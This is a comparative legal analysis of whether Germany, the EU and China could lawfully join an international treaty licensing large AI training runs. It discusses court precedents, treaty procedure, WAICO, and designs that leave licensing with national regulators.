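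In *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court declared the act of approval void because it lacked the votes of two-thirds of the Bundestag's members. Article 23 requires that majority for EU measures that change the Basic Law in substance. The new patent court was not an EU institution, but the judges applied Article 23 to any treaty that supplements the EU's programme or is otherwise closely tied to it. The patent agreement met this test because only EU countries could join, it replaced a procedure in the EU treaties for which governments had never reached the necessary unanimity, and the new court's judges would apply EU law. The agreement also changed the Basic Law in substance, because it took cases away from the German courts to which the Basic Law assigns judicial power.

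Three judges dissented. They thought that citizens should not be able to challenge a transfer merely because parliament had used the wrong procedure. They also warned that the ruling extended the two-thirds requirement to transfers that Article 24(1) had covered, and that parliament would now seek a two-thirds majority as a precaution whenever a treaty had close ties to the EU.

The Bundestag passed the statute again on 26 November 2020, this time with the required majority, and the Bundesrat approved it on 18 December. New complainants challenged it, including an AI software company that feared it might one day face a patent dispute before the new court. The Federal President delayed signing the statute. In June 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to block it because the complaints were inadmissible. The software company could not show that it would ever appear before the patent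 court, which opened in June 2023.

A worldwide AI treaty would probably stay under Article 24(1), because the United States and China would be parties and the treaty would not replace a procedure that the EU treaties already provide. That could change if EU countries set up their own licensing body by a separate treaty and told it to apply EU law. In that case, giving the company a proper tribunal might itself trigger the two-thirds requirement, since the tribunal would take cases away from German courts. A cautious government would seek a two-thirds majority, much as the dissenting judges predicted.

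### Committees that a treaty creates

The free trade agreement between the EU and Canada raised the problem of decisions that a treaty's committee makes later. Its Joint Committee can adopt binding interpretations of the agreement and decide on amendments to the protocols and annexes, which make up most of the text. The EU and Canada are represented on the committee and must both agree to its decisions, but Germany has no seat. EU governments normally settle the Union's position in such a committee by qualified majority, so the others could outvote Germany before the committee met.

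More than 190,000 people challenged Germany's consent to applying the agreement provisionally. The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) doubted that the committee's decisions would have enough democratic legitimacy. It did not have to decide the question, because the governments had stated on the record that they would settle the Union's positions in the committee by common accord, so no position could pass without Germany's consent. The Commission had also promised not to propose any amendment or binding interpretation for the time being, and the governments had left the investment tribunal out of provisional application.

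A committee that can lower a FLOP threshold would raise the same doubt. If the EU held one seat on the treaty body's council, a similar statement could give Germany a veto over the EU's vote. That might satisfy the German judges, but every other EU government would have the veto too. If the council decided by majority, it could still lower the threshold even if Germany blocked the EU's vote.

### Complaints about the World Health Organization

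Complaints about other international bodies have recently failed without the court deciding the main issue. In 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) amended the International Health Regulations, its rules for responding to public health threats. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not objected in time. Pfeil explained in an opinion for a Bundestag hearing that the amendments still needed a federal statute under Article 59(2) to have effect within Germany.

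Parliament passed that statute in late 2025, and opponents complained that it gave the WHO and its Director-General legislative and executive power. In March 2026, the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) declined to hear the case. In its briefly reasoned *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2026), the court found that the complainants had not explained how the statute affected them personally and had not shown that an unconstitutional transfer to the WHO had taken place. The decision leaves open whether the health rules transfer any power and whether such a transfer would be lawful.

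The court rejected an earlier complaint about the WHO's planned pandemic treaty because governments were still negotiating and there was no act of approval to challenge, according to *Karlsruhe weist Beschwerde gegen künftigen Pandemievertrag zurück*. More than 1,600 nearly identical complaints were pending at the time.

Opponents of an AI treaty would have a short time to prevent ratification. They could sue once both chambers had passed the act of approval, and would want a ruling before Germany became bound internationally. A company planning to train a model could show more easily than a worried citizen that the act affected it, and a company that the treaty body had already refused a license would have the clearest case.

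### Whether Germany still holds the power

The Bundestag can transfer only powers that Germany has. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, may prevent Germany from joining an AI treaty by itself.

The AI Act does not require a licence for training. It regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, when developers put them on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, so the company's model would qualify. The company would have to document how it trained the model and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the company's run, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks and adds duties to assess and reduce them. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

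Under the EU treaties, the Union has exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". To decide whether an agreement meets this test, the EU Court of Justice considers how much of its subject EU rules already cover and how those rules are likely to develop. An agreement can meet the test without contradicting EU rules. In 2002, the court ruled against parts of Germany's aviation agreement with the United States because they dealt with matters that EU rules already covered.

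Germany could argue that the AI Act does not cover training licences, since it exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Act also exempts AI for military, defence and national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission could answer that the Act was meant to create one market for AI, and that its preamble rules out national restrictions on developing AI systems unless the Act authorises them. A German training licence would affect which models could reach that market. The Court of Justice has also held that governments cannot escape EU law just by citing security, particularly when they regulate private companies.

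The Commission probably has the better case for commercial models, and practice supports it too. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU signed it, and its member states did not sign separately.

An AI treaty would probably cover more than commercial training, however, and the power over its other parts is divided.

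| Part of the treaty | Who would probably have to agree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for training commercial models | The EU | The treaty would affect the AI Act |
| Limits on exporting AI chips | The EU | The EU has exclusive power over trade policy |
| A tribunal that takes companies' disputes away from national courts | The EU and its member states | The Court of Justice required member states' consent to such a tribunal in 2017 |
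| Limits on military and intelligence models | The member states | National security remains their responsibility |

The likely result is a "mixed" agreement, which the EU and its member states join side by side. The Bundestag prefers this route, and in September 2016 it asked the government to work towards treating the Canadian trade agreement as mixed (Federal Constitutional Court 2021). In 2022 the court questioned whether the Basic Law would allow the EU to have comprehensive power to conclude trade treaties alone, because this could reduce the member states' standing in international law.

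A mixed AI treaty would have a nuclear precedent. In 1978, the Court of Justice ruled that member states could join a convention on protecting nuclear materials only if Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, joined too.

If the AI treaty admitted only states, the EU would have to act through its members, as it has done with the WHO's health rules. According to a document before the Austrian Parliament, the EU's governments, meeting in the Council, asked member states to accept the 2024 amendments to those rules "in the interest of the Union". Under a similar arrangement, Germany would sign the AI treaty, but the EU would decide how Germany could vote on commercial models.

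### What the EU Court of Justice requires

The EU cannot freely hand over its powers either. In a 1977 opinion on a fund for barges on the Rhine, the Court of Justice accepted that the Community could create an international institution with a non-member country and give that institution the power to make binding decisions. It noted that the fund's statute defined these powers so clearly that they were only executive. But it rejected the draft agreement, partly because it gave individual member states a role that belonged to the Community's institutions.

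Under this test, a treaty body could probably measure training runs and apply a fixed list of banned techniques, but a general power to refuse whatever it considers unsafe would be much more doubtful. The court has since allowed some expert judgment. In 2014, it upheld an EU agency's emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall, because the legislation set conditions for using the power and courts could review it. Because that agency was part of the EU, the case is only a partial guide to an international body.

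The Court of Justice also protects what it calls the autonomy of EU law, under which the EU's own courts must have the final word on what that law means. In 2011, it rejected an early plan for a common patent court that would have included non-EU countries. That court would have interpreted EU law outside the EU's judicial system and taken cases from the national courts that normally refer questions to the Court of Justice. Governments then redesigned it as the Unified Patent Court.

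The court approved the Canadian agreement's investment tribunal in 2019. That tribunal may consider EU law only as a fact, and it must follow the interpretation of that law by the EU's courts and authorities. The court also found that the tribunal could not question the level of protection the EU chose for public interests such as safety.

German courts applied this doctrine after the Court of Justice ruled against investment arbitration between EU countries in 2018, setting aside an award of about €22.1 million that a Dutch insurer had won against Slovakia. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the insurer's complaint, according to its *Constitutional complaints challenging the reversal of an arbitral award* (2024). The law is less settled for treaties with countries outside the EU, which an AI agreement would resemble more closely. Völkerrechtsblog's *An Unwarranted Free Pass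 for Extra-EU ISDS* (2026) argues that German rulings on investment disputes under such treaties conflict with EU law.

An AI tribunal could satisfy both German and European judges if it reviewed the treaty body's decisions under the treaty alone. It could decide whether a company's training run exceeded the FLOP limit or used a banned technique, but it should not decide what the AI Act means.

### The refused run in Germany

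Suppose the EU and Germany have both joined the treaty, and an EU regulation requires the Commission to deny a licence whenever the treaty body refuses approval. If the Commission denies a company's application on that ground, the company could challenge the denial in the EU's courts under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The *Kadi* case of 2008 would be a useful precedent. The EU had frozen a man's assets because the United Nations Security Council had listed him, but had given him neither the reasons nor a hearing. The Court of Justice annulled the measure, holding that the EU's duty to the Security Council did not excuse these failures. The German Constitutional Court would probably stay out of the company's case, as it promised in *Solange II*.

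If the treaty body's refusal took effect without a decision by the Commission or a German agency, the company would have no such decision to challenge and would depend mainly on the treaty's own tribunal.

The company might have its simplest argument if Germany had joined alone. It could argue that only the EU had the power to agree to the licensing requirement. EU law takes precedence over an ordinary German statute, so the company could ask a German court to disregard the requirement. If the court was unsure, it could refer the question to the Court of Justice. If the company won, Germany would still be obliged to the other parties to impose a ban that it could not enforce at home.

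## China's treaty law and its position on sovereignty

If an international body refused to license a German company, the company could ask a constitutional court whether Germany was allowed to give that body the power. A company in China could not, because Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute or a treaty, and the institution that ratifies treaties also has the final say on what the constitution means. China may therefore join an arrangement that its constitution forbids without anyone being able to stop it. The government may also reject an arrangement that no rule forbids.

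### Who makes and ends treaties

Under the 1982 Constitution, the State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) decides whether to ratify the important ones and whether to end them. The President then carries out the decision as a formality. The Standing Committee has about 170 members and acts for the full Congress, which meets once a year.

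A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires some treaties to go to the NPC Standing Committee, including political treaties, treaties on territory and any treaty whose terms differ from a Chinese statute. The State Council can approve most other agreements by itself. To amend a treaty or withdraw from it, China follows the procedure it used to join. The State Council added more detailed rules in 2023, but the Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, does not schedule a revision of the 1990 law.

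A treaty on AI licensing would almost certainly need approval from a majority of the NPC Standing Committee's members. Approval can come quickly. China signed the agreement on a new AI organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and less than four months later the committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) ratified it in a single sentence.

None of these provisions authorizes or forbids the transfer of sovereign powers to an international organization, whereas Article 24(1) of the German Basic Law authorizes it. A Chinese lawyer who opposed international licensing could argue that the Constitution forbids such a transfer because it doesn't authorize one. Under the Constitution, the people exercise state power through the people's congresses, which create and supervise the agencies that administer the law, but no congress would have created the treaty body or be able to supervise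 it.

One could answer that the Constitution does not limit the subject of the treaties the Standing Committee may ratify, so the people's own representatives would be making the choice. Either reading is consistent with the text.

### Constitutional review of treaties

Article 30 of the NPC Standing Committee's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides that treaties China joins "shall not contravene the Constitution," a limit that the Constitution itself does not state. Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, describes this as the first time a Chinese statute explicitly recognized that the Constitution ranks above treaties. He argues that the law opened more things to constitutional review, and that reviewers can measure them against the Constitution's principles and spirit as well as its provisions.

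The reference to spirit would help opponents of international licensing, because they could not point to a specific ban. The Constitution's preamble commits China to independence and mutual respect for sovereignty, and opponents could plausibly argue that a foreign veto over a Chinese laboratory's work violates the spirit of that commitment.

This argument would be hard to bring before an independent reviewer. The Standing Committee conducts constitutional review, with help from its legal staff and an NPC committee on the Constitution, so if it had ratified the AI treaty, it would be reviewing its own decision. The full NPC can annul the Standing Committee's decisions, but it appears never to have annulled a treaty's ratification. In practice, someone would have to raise a serious constitutional objection before ratification, while officials were still preparing the text. Review seems more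 useful for agreements that the State Council approved alone, because the Standing Committee would then be reviewing another institution's decision.

A company could suggest a review but could not compel one. Under the Legislation Law, which the Congress revised in 2023, only certain state bodies can formally request review of a regulation that may conflict with the Constitution, including the State Council, the Supreme People's Court and the standing committees of provincial congresses. The Standing Committee's staff study suggestions from companies and citizens and decide whether to take them further.

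The Legislation Law also provides for suggestions to review regulations but does not mention treaties. So the company would do better to challenge the State Council regulation that implemented the treaty than the treaty itself. The company might eventually receive a reply, but the regulation would stay in force until then. The rules could improve, since the 2026 legislative plan calls for research into a dedicated law on this kind of review.

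Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law may matter more to other governments than Article 30, which concerns what China may agree to. Article 31 provides that applying a treaty must not undermine China's sovereignty, national security or public interests, and it could affect each decision the treaty body makes after China joins. In *China's Foreign Relations Law*, Rudolf, a researcher at Yale Law School, considers it the law's most worrying provision. He points out that the wording is vague, that the government could read it broadly and that its view of what counts as harm may change.

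If the treaty body refused a Chinese company's training run and the government then concluded that stopping the run would harm national security, Article 31 would give officials a reason in Chinese law not to enforce the refusal. It would not excuse China internationally, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, bars a state from citing its own law to justify breaking a treaty. But the other parties would know in advance that Chinese law contained this exception, and they might trust a Chinese promise less because of it.

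### How Chinese courts treat treaties

China's Constitution does not specify whether courts may apply a treaty directly. The Organization for the Study of Treaty Law's *China's Treaty-Making Process* calls the country's approach predominantly dualist, meaning that a treaty needs domestic legislation to take effect inside the country, but Chinese courts do apply some treaties directly in commercial disputes. They regularly apply the United Nations convention on international sales contracts, and in 2023 the Supreme People's Court told judges to prefer a treaty to a conflicting statute in civil and commercial cases with a foreign element, unless China had made a reservation.

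The description fits licensing better, however, because a licence is a matter between a company and the government. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court issued rules for lawsuits against government agencies over international trade. The rules required judges to decide these cases under Chinese law and, if a Chinese provision had more than one reasonable meaning, to choose the one consistent with China's treaties. In 2014 the legislature deleted a clause that had given treaties priority over the statute on suing government agencies.

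A Chinese court would therefore be unlikely to treat a treaty body's refusal as law if China had only ratified the treaty. The American result under *Medellín* is similar, though Chinese judges have less discretion to decide otherwise.

Chinese law already has one general method for making an international body's later decisions binding on companies. Under Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes a notice of each binding sanctions resolution that the UN Security Council adopts, and everyone in China must then obey the notice. The legislature passed the law in 2023 without knowing whom the Security Council would later sanction, and it does not vote on each resolution.

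This is a useful precedent for an AI treaty because the Standing Committee saw no constitutional problem in giving effect to future international decisions. Its two important limits are that a Chinese ministry issues the notice and that China can veto any Security Council sanction it opposes.

### Who may create and grant a licence

China's Administrative Licensing Law, adopted in 2003, limits which state bodies can require a licence. A statute can create a licence for activities that affect national security or public safety, among others. If there is no statute, the State Council can create the licence by regulation, or by a decision when necessary. Ministries cannot create new licences on their own.

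China already regulates AI services offered to the public, but no published statute appears to require a licence for AI training as such, so China would have to create one. Under the 2026 legislative plan, legislation on the "healthy development" of AI is still at the research and drafting stage. The State Council could create a training licence by regulation without waiting for that legislation.

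Granting the licence is more of a problem for a treaty body. Under the 2003 law, government agencies grant licences within their legal powers, and an agency may entrust this work only to another agency. An organization that is not an agency can grant licences in its own name only if it manages public affairs and a law or regulation has authorised it.

A treaty body has no such authorisation today, so it could not license the company without new legislation. The 2003 law does not expressly limit authorised organisations to Chinese ones, so a supporter of the treaty could argue that a new statute or regulation would be enough. But an authorised organisation must follow the rules for government agencies. It must normally decide within twenty days, give reasons for a refusal and tell the applicant how to appeal or sue. The treaty body would probably be immune from such lawsuits, and few governments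 would agree to let Chinese judges review its decisions.

The Standing Committee could pass a special statute exempting the treaty body from those rules. A regulation would be a weaker basis, because the State Council cannot override a statute. International licensing therefore remains possible under the Administrative Licensing Law, but it would be hard to introduce quietly, because the legislature would have to decide openly that a foreign institution may refuse permission to Chinese companies and need not answer to a Chinese court.

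The treaty body could take part more easily as a technical expert. The 2003 law lets qualified professional organizations carry out inspections and tests for an agency. The body could measure how much computation the company planned to use, and a Chinese agency would decide how to respond.

### What the government says it will accept

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It called on countries to respect each other's sovereignty when supplying AI products and services, and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development of AI. It also called for risk-based testing and for keeping AI under human control, and supported discussions within the United Nations on creating an international institution to govern AI.

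China has thus been open to an international institution from the start. But the Initiative does not propose that such an institution approve particular projects, and foreign approval would be hard to reconcile with respect for sovereignty.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles and treats the United Nations as the main channel for governance. On safety, it recommends risk assessments, shared information about threats and a framework that many countries could accept, but it includes no computing limit or international licence.

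Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that Chinese officials presented the proposed organization as a supplement to the United Nations in which each member could develop AI according to its own circumstances. Requiring foreign approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP would give members much less freedom than that.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, WAICO is to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build expertise, coordinate their rules and technical standards, and encourage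 open-source work. It covers only civilian AI, and Magliveras lists neither licensing nor inspection among its functions.

More surprisingly, WAICO's voting rules give China no veto, even though the organization has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its Council tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. The Foreign Ministry had counted 38 founding members by November. If all of them joined, 18 votes could be enough to outvote China. A member can leave with a year's notice.

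This is some evidence that China does not insist on a veto in every international body, but it is weak evidence about licensing, because losing a vote on a training programme or a technical standard would not stop a Chinese company from doing anything. China can also expect the other members to be friendly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy signed, and describes WAICO as an initiative to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries.

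Magliveras thinks WAICO could in time produce binding rules without a new treaty. That seems optimistic, because the functions he lists are mostly to coordinate and promote. WAICO did not legally exist when China ratified its founding agreement in November 2026. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China's was the first, according to Yicai's report on a Foreign Ministry briefing, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The ministry's spokesman said China would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries.

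Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees a broader shift in Chinese diplomacy, from supplying infrastructure and technical standards to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. If Basu is right, China will want more decisions about AI to be made internationally, and may accept some that bind states. But China has not offered, in its published texts, to let any international body make decisions about a particular Chinese company.

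### What China has accepted before

The commitments China has made are a better guide to what it might sign than its official statements about sovereignty, which tend to be broad. In some of those commitments, China has accepted considerable limits on its sovereignty.

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have since visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times. China cannot veto these routine visits. As far as is publicly known, no country has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The inspections led to a constitutional argument in the United States, but the Standing Committee approved the Convention without a comparable public dispute.

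Under regulations that the State Council issued in 1995, Chinese authorities approve the production of the most dangerous chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons do not decide which chemicals a Chinese company may make. China can also reject a particular inspector when the organization proposes its list, so it could have its plants inspected without ever admitting an American. The 2025 draft agreement would not allow that, because an American inspector has to sign.

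Nuclear safeguards constrain China even less. China has nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it to accept IAEA inspections, but it agreed to some in 1988. China provides a list of civilian facilities, the IAEA chooses which to inspect, and China may remove a facility from the list. China's nuclear regulator licenses the reactors.

China's commitments on ozone go further than either of these in one respect. China has belonged to the Montreal Protocol since 1991, so the other parties can lower its production limits for ozone-depleting chemicals over its objection. Chinese officials then divide the permitted amount among Chinese companies.

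| Arrangement | What the international body decides | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Which declared plants to inspect | Licences for making chemicals; a right to reject individual inspectors |
| Nuclear safeguards | Which of the listed facilities to inspect | The list itself; licences for reactors |
| Montreal Protocol | The national production limit, by majority if necessary | Each company's quota |
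| UN sanctions | Whom to sanction and how | A veto in the Security Council; the notice that binds companies |
| WAICO | Its own programmes and common standards | All regulation of Chinese companies |

China has accepted foreign inspectors, majority votes and numerical limits that it cannot change alone. None of these arrangements let foreigners decide whether a Chinese company could carry out a particular project. The closest case is UN sanctions, which can forbid others to trade with a named company, but China can veto them.

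China could still accept such a power. The United States and Germany have also seldom accepted one, and no other country has offered China an agreement of this kind on AI. China's record shows what it found acceptable in exchange for the benefits of those treaties. It might concede more for a treaty that also stopped American companies from training dangerous models.

### Whether the obstacle is legal or political

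On one reading, the obstacle is entirely political. The Standing Committee can ratify the treaty, pass the statute that gives it effect and interpret the Constitution to allow both, and no court can overrule it. If the Constitution did need a clause on transferring powers, the National People's Congress could add one by a two-thirds vote. In March 2018, the Congress adopted constitutional amendments by 2,958 votes to 2.

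The Communist Party's role supports this reading. The Foreign Relations Law places foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership". Under the 2026 legislative plan, the Standing Committee is to consult the Party's central leadership on major questions in legislation. China Brief's *Characterizing China's Rule of Law* argues that Chinese law binds officials but does not restrain the country's top leaders. If those leaders wanted international AI licensing, legislators would be unlikely to block it on constitutional grounds.

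China's response to international rulings also suggests that it is concerned with control rather than legal form. In 2016, an international tribunal ruled against much of China's claim to the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part, declared the ruling void. Yet it has accepted binding rulings by the World Trade Organization since 2001 and has often changed its laws to comply. China's constitution was the same in both cases, so the constitution cannot explain the difference.

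The other reading is that the law has some effect. Ministries and agencies need a legal basis for what they do, and the Administrative Licensing Law gives them none for obeying a treaty body. Since 2023, officials who draft a treaty have also had to consider whether it contravenes the Constitution. An official who opposed the licence could use these rules to delay it, demand a statute or send the text back to the negotiators. Article 30 could therefore be quite effective inside the government, even though a company could never use it in court.

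Chinese negotiators could also cite these legal rules, telling their American counterparts that China's own law prevents them from accepting foreign approval. The Americans would have reason to be sceptical, since the Chinese government could change that law within months, but they might find it hard to object when they had constitutional problems of their own.

The political reading better explains whether China would agree to an international licence, and the legal reading how it would have to do so. I would be more confident of this if China had ever seriously considered a treaty that gave foreigners power over individual companies, because its lawyers would then have had to say publicly what the Constitution allows.

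### The company's run in China

Suppose a company in Hangzhou plans to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the treaty body refuses approval. If China has ratified the treaty but passed no law to carry it out, the company probably breaks no Chinese law by starting. It would still be unwise to rely on this, because the State Council could create a licence by regulation, and the government has many informal ways to make a company stop.

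If a Chinese statute orders a ministry to deny a licence whenever the treaty body refuses, the company has more rights than it would have under the treaty alone, because the ministry must give reasons and the company can sue it. The ministry might argue that the court cannot hear the case, since Chinese courts do not hear lawsuits about acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, but that exclusion fits a decision about one company's application rather poorly. Even if the court heard the case, it could not rule on whether the legislature was entitled to give the treaty body that power.

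The 2025 draft would require more changes to Chinese law. The treaty body would receive the company's code and training data, but Chinese law requires a security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad. The American inspector would need permission to enter China, and the Foreign Relations Law lets the state deny it. If China refused entry, it would break the treaty and the company would still lack approval.

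China might also want the run stopped. If the American inspector approved a Chinese company's run and the Chinese inspector did not, only the Chinese government could take up the company's case, and it would be the government that had blocked the run. The company would then be in much the same position as it is today, when its government can already prevent it from training a model.

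## Designs that leave the licence with national regulators

In the United States, Germany and China, a company has more ways to contest a licence refusal if it comes from a national authority rather than an international body. Treaty drafters can leave licensing to the national authority and give the treaty body a veto, control over the total amount of training, or only a copy of each application. The less the treaty body decides about individual companies, the fewer constitutional objections remain, but the more other states must trust a foreign regulator.

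### When the treaty body can stop the run

In the strongest design, the treaty body licenses the company directly. It examines the company's code and data and makes the decision, which national officials only enforce. The company cannot lawfully begin its run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP until the body approves it. The 2025 draft agreement does this through inspectors from two governments.

A treaty could instead require national regulators to obey the treaty body. A company would apply to a national agency, which would forward the application to the treaty body and then grant or refuse the licence as that body decides. The company could then sue a domestic agency, but a court would have little to review if the statute leaves the agency no choice.

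Under non-objection, the national agency examines the application first. If it is satisfied, it grants a licence that takes effect after, say, thirty days unless the treaty body objects. The company can therefore go ahead with the run even if the treaty body is slow or deadlocked. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues has a limited version of this design, which would let the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) presume approval for certain activities in the middle band, such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

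A non-objection rule makes the constitutional problem rarer but does not remove it. If an objection cancels the licence, an international body has still vetoed the company's project, and the company can also argue that its own government had found the training run acceptable. However, if an American officer had the power to cancel the objection and used it, the licence would take effect.

In a milder version, an objection would only suspend the licence. The national agency would have to reconsider, answer the objection in writing and then decide for itself. The treaty body would become an adviser entitled to a reply, a role that American and German constitutional law both accept fairly easily.

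### A national ceiling

The treaty body could also limit how much training a country allows and let the national regulator choose which companies to license. The parties would agree on an annual total for each country. The regulator would license training runs until it reached that total, and the treaty body would check the figures.

Suppose the United States may license a total of 10²⁵ FLOP a year for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The company's run would use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of that. If the agency had already licensed 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 2 × 10²³ would remain, and the company would have to wait until the next year or shrink its model. It could challenge how the agency chose among applicants, but that would be an ordinary lawsuit about an American agency's decision.

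Arms control offers many precedents for numerical ceilings. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the 1991 START treaty, which required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The treaties themselves contained those limits, so the Senate could read them before it voted. The American objection about delegation applies again if a treaty body can later lower the ceiling and a statute automatically adopts the new figure, as the Clean Air Act appears to do for adjustments under the Montreal Protocol.

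A cap on the annual total treats harmless and dangerous runs alike, so a government could use its whole allowance on the project that worries other states most. A cap on each run would limit the size of that project. Under either kind of cap, other states could not stop a run that stayed within the limits, even if its methods alarmed them.

### Certifying the state

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that the treaty body should not deal with companies' applications at all. They would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". The system would work in four steps:

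1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The IAIO audits the state, checking both its laws and its capacity to enforce them reliably.
4. Certified states restrict trade with uncertified ones.

The closest model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for pilots' licences but does not issue them. It also audits how well countries oversee their airlines and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

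Under the AI sanction, certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and would not export specialised chips to that country. Trager and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which a state must write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. In the stricter version, the punishment would happen by default, and a government would have to act to prevent it.

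Under the proposal, national regulators would grant three kinds of licence. One would cover developing and deploying a frontier model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Another would cover companies that train with more than a certain amount of computation, and the third would cover data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips.

The company's run would use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, too little to need the first licence. If the company owned the 800 chips that could finish the run in about a week, its data centre would also be below the example threshold. If it rented them from a data centre above that threshold, the operator would need a licence and could not serve a company that lacked a required licence. The company might need a licence too, depending on a threshold that Trager and colleagues leave open.

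If a lower threshold did cover the run and an American agency licensed it after a careless review, the IAIO could not cancel the licence. It could, however, find that the United States was failing to enforce the standards and withdraw the country's certification. The run would remain lawful in Texas, but the company might be unable to sell products based on the model in certified countries.

Leaving the licence with national regulators almost eliminates the constitutional objections to it, because no international decision changes what a company may do at home. The constitutionality of the import restrictions is less clear. If an American statute banned goods from any country that the IAIO declined to certify, an importer could argue that Congress had let an outside body decide which goods were legal. The government could defend the ban as contingent legislation more easily than a mandatory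 refusal of a licence, since the IAIO would be judging another country's regulation rather than an American company's project.

The aviation model avoids even that argument, because the FAA makes its own finding. But an American official who could disagree with the IAIO could also decline to impose the ban, so a law based on this model might not satisfy the stricter version of certification.

Germany could license companies under this design without transferring sovereign powers, though the EU would have to adopt the trade restrictions. China already uses international standards in a similar way. As Trager and colleagues note, its aviation law recognises foreign crew licences only if they were issued under requirements that meet ICAO's minimum. China might still refuse to join, because it opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development.

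Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators because international inspectors might learn companies' technical secrets and pass them on, because national regulators can respond faster to violations, and because the arrangement preserves national sovereignty and flexibility. None of these reasons is constitutional, and Trager and colleagues do not present certification as a way round constitutional limits. They point out that states could set up such a system without granting the organisation any specific authority by treaty. That would be a large advantage in the United States, where a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but they make the point only as a comparison with aviation.

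The main weakness is that the sanction falls on a whole country and comes late. An audit might reveal bad licensing only after a company had trained the model. Smaller states would probably fear losing their certification, but most of the world seems unlikely to refuse American or Chinese AI because of one badly reviewed training run. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could weaken the stricter version or end the system.

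### National preapproval with an international monitor

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting an international agency look more closely at individual projects. Companies would first have to notify their governments of large training runs and later submit a risk assessment. This could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those regulators require for nuclear power plants. Eventually, a company might need its national regulator's approval before starting such a run.

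An International AI Agency would write common standards and monitor whether states and companies followed them. It could begin by checking whether companies kept to their published safety policies. Later it might send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips to detect whether they were being used for an undeclared run, without revealing what they were computing. Inspections of data centres would come last, and Belfield expects them to take a long time to set up, since the IAEA agreed on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

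Parties to a separate Secure Chips Agreement would sanction states that failed to comply by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to them. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear exports only to states that comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield argues that chips suit this approach well because few companies can make them and each generation soon becomes outdated, so a state could not stockpile enough to ignore the sanction for long.

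This proposal's thresholds are around 10²⁶ FLOP, two hundred times the size of the company's run, so the company would need no approval. If a lower threshold applied, the company would submit its safety case to the American, European or Chinese regulator. The international agency might inspect the data centre and report a violation, but it could not grant or refuse the licence. In the United States, the main remaining constitutional question would be the one Yoo raised about foreign inspectors on private property.

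Belfield's reasons are also political and practical, not constitutional. He cites national security, the benefits of common standards and the fear that some states will undercut others. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, so his proposal is of limited use for a treaty between the United States and China. The sanction also depends on American-led export controls, so it would be a poor way to discipline the United States.

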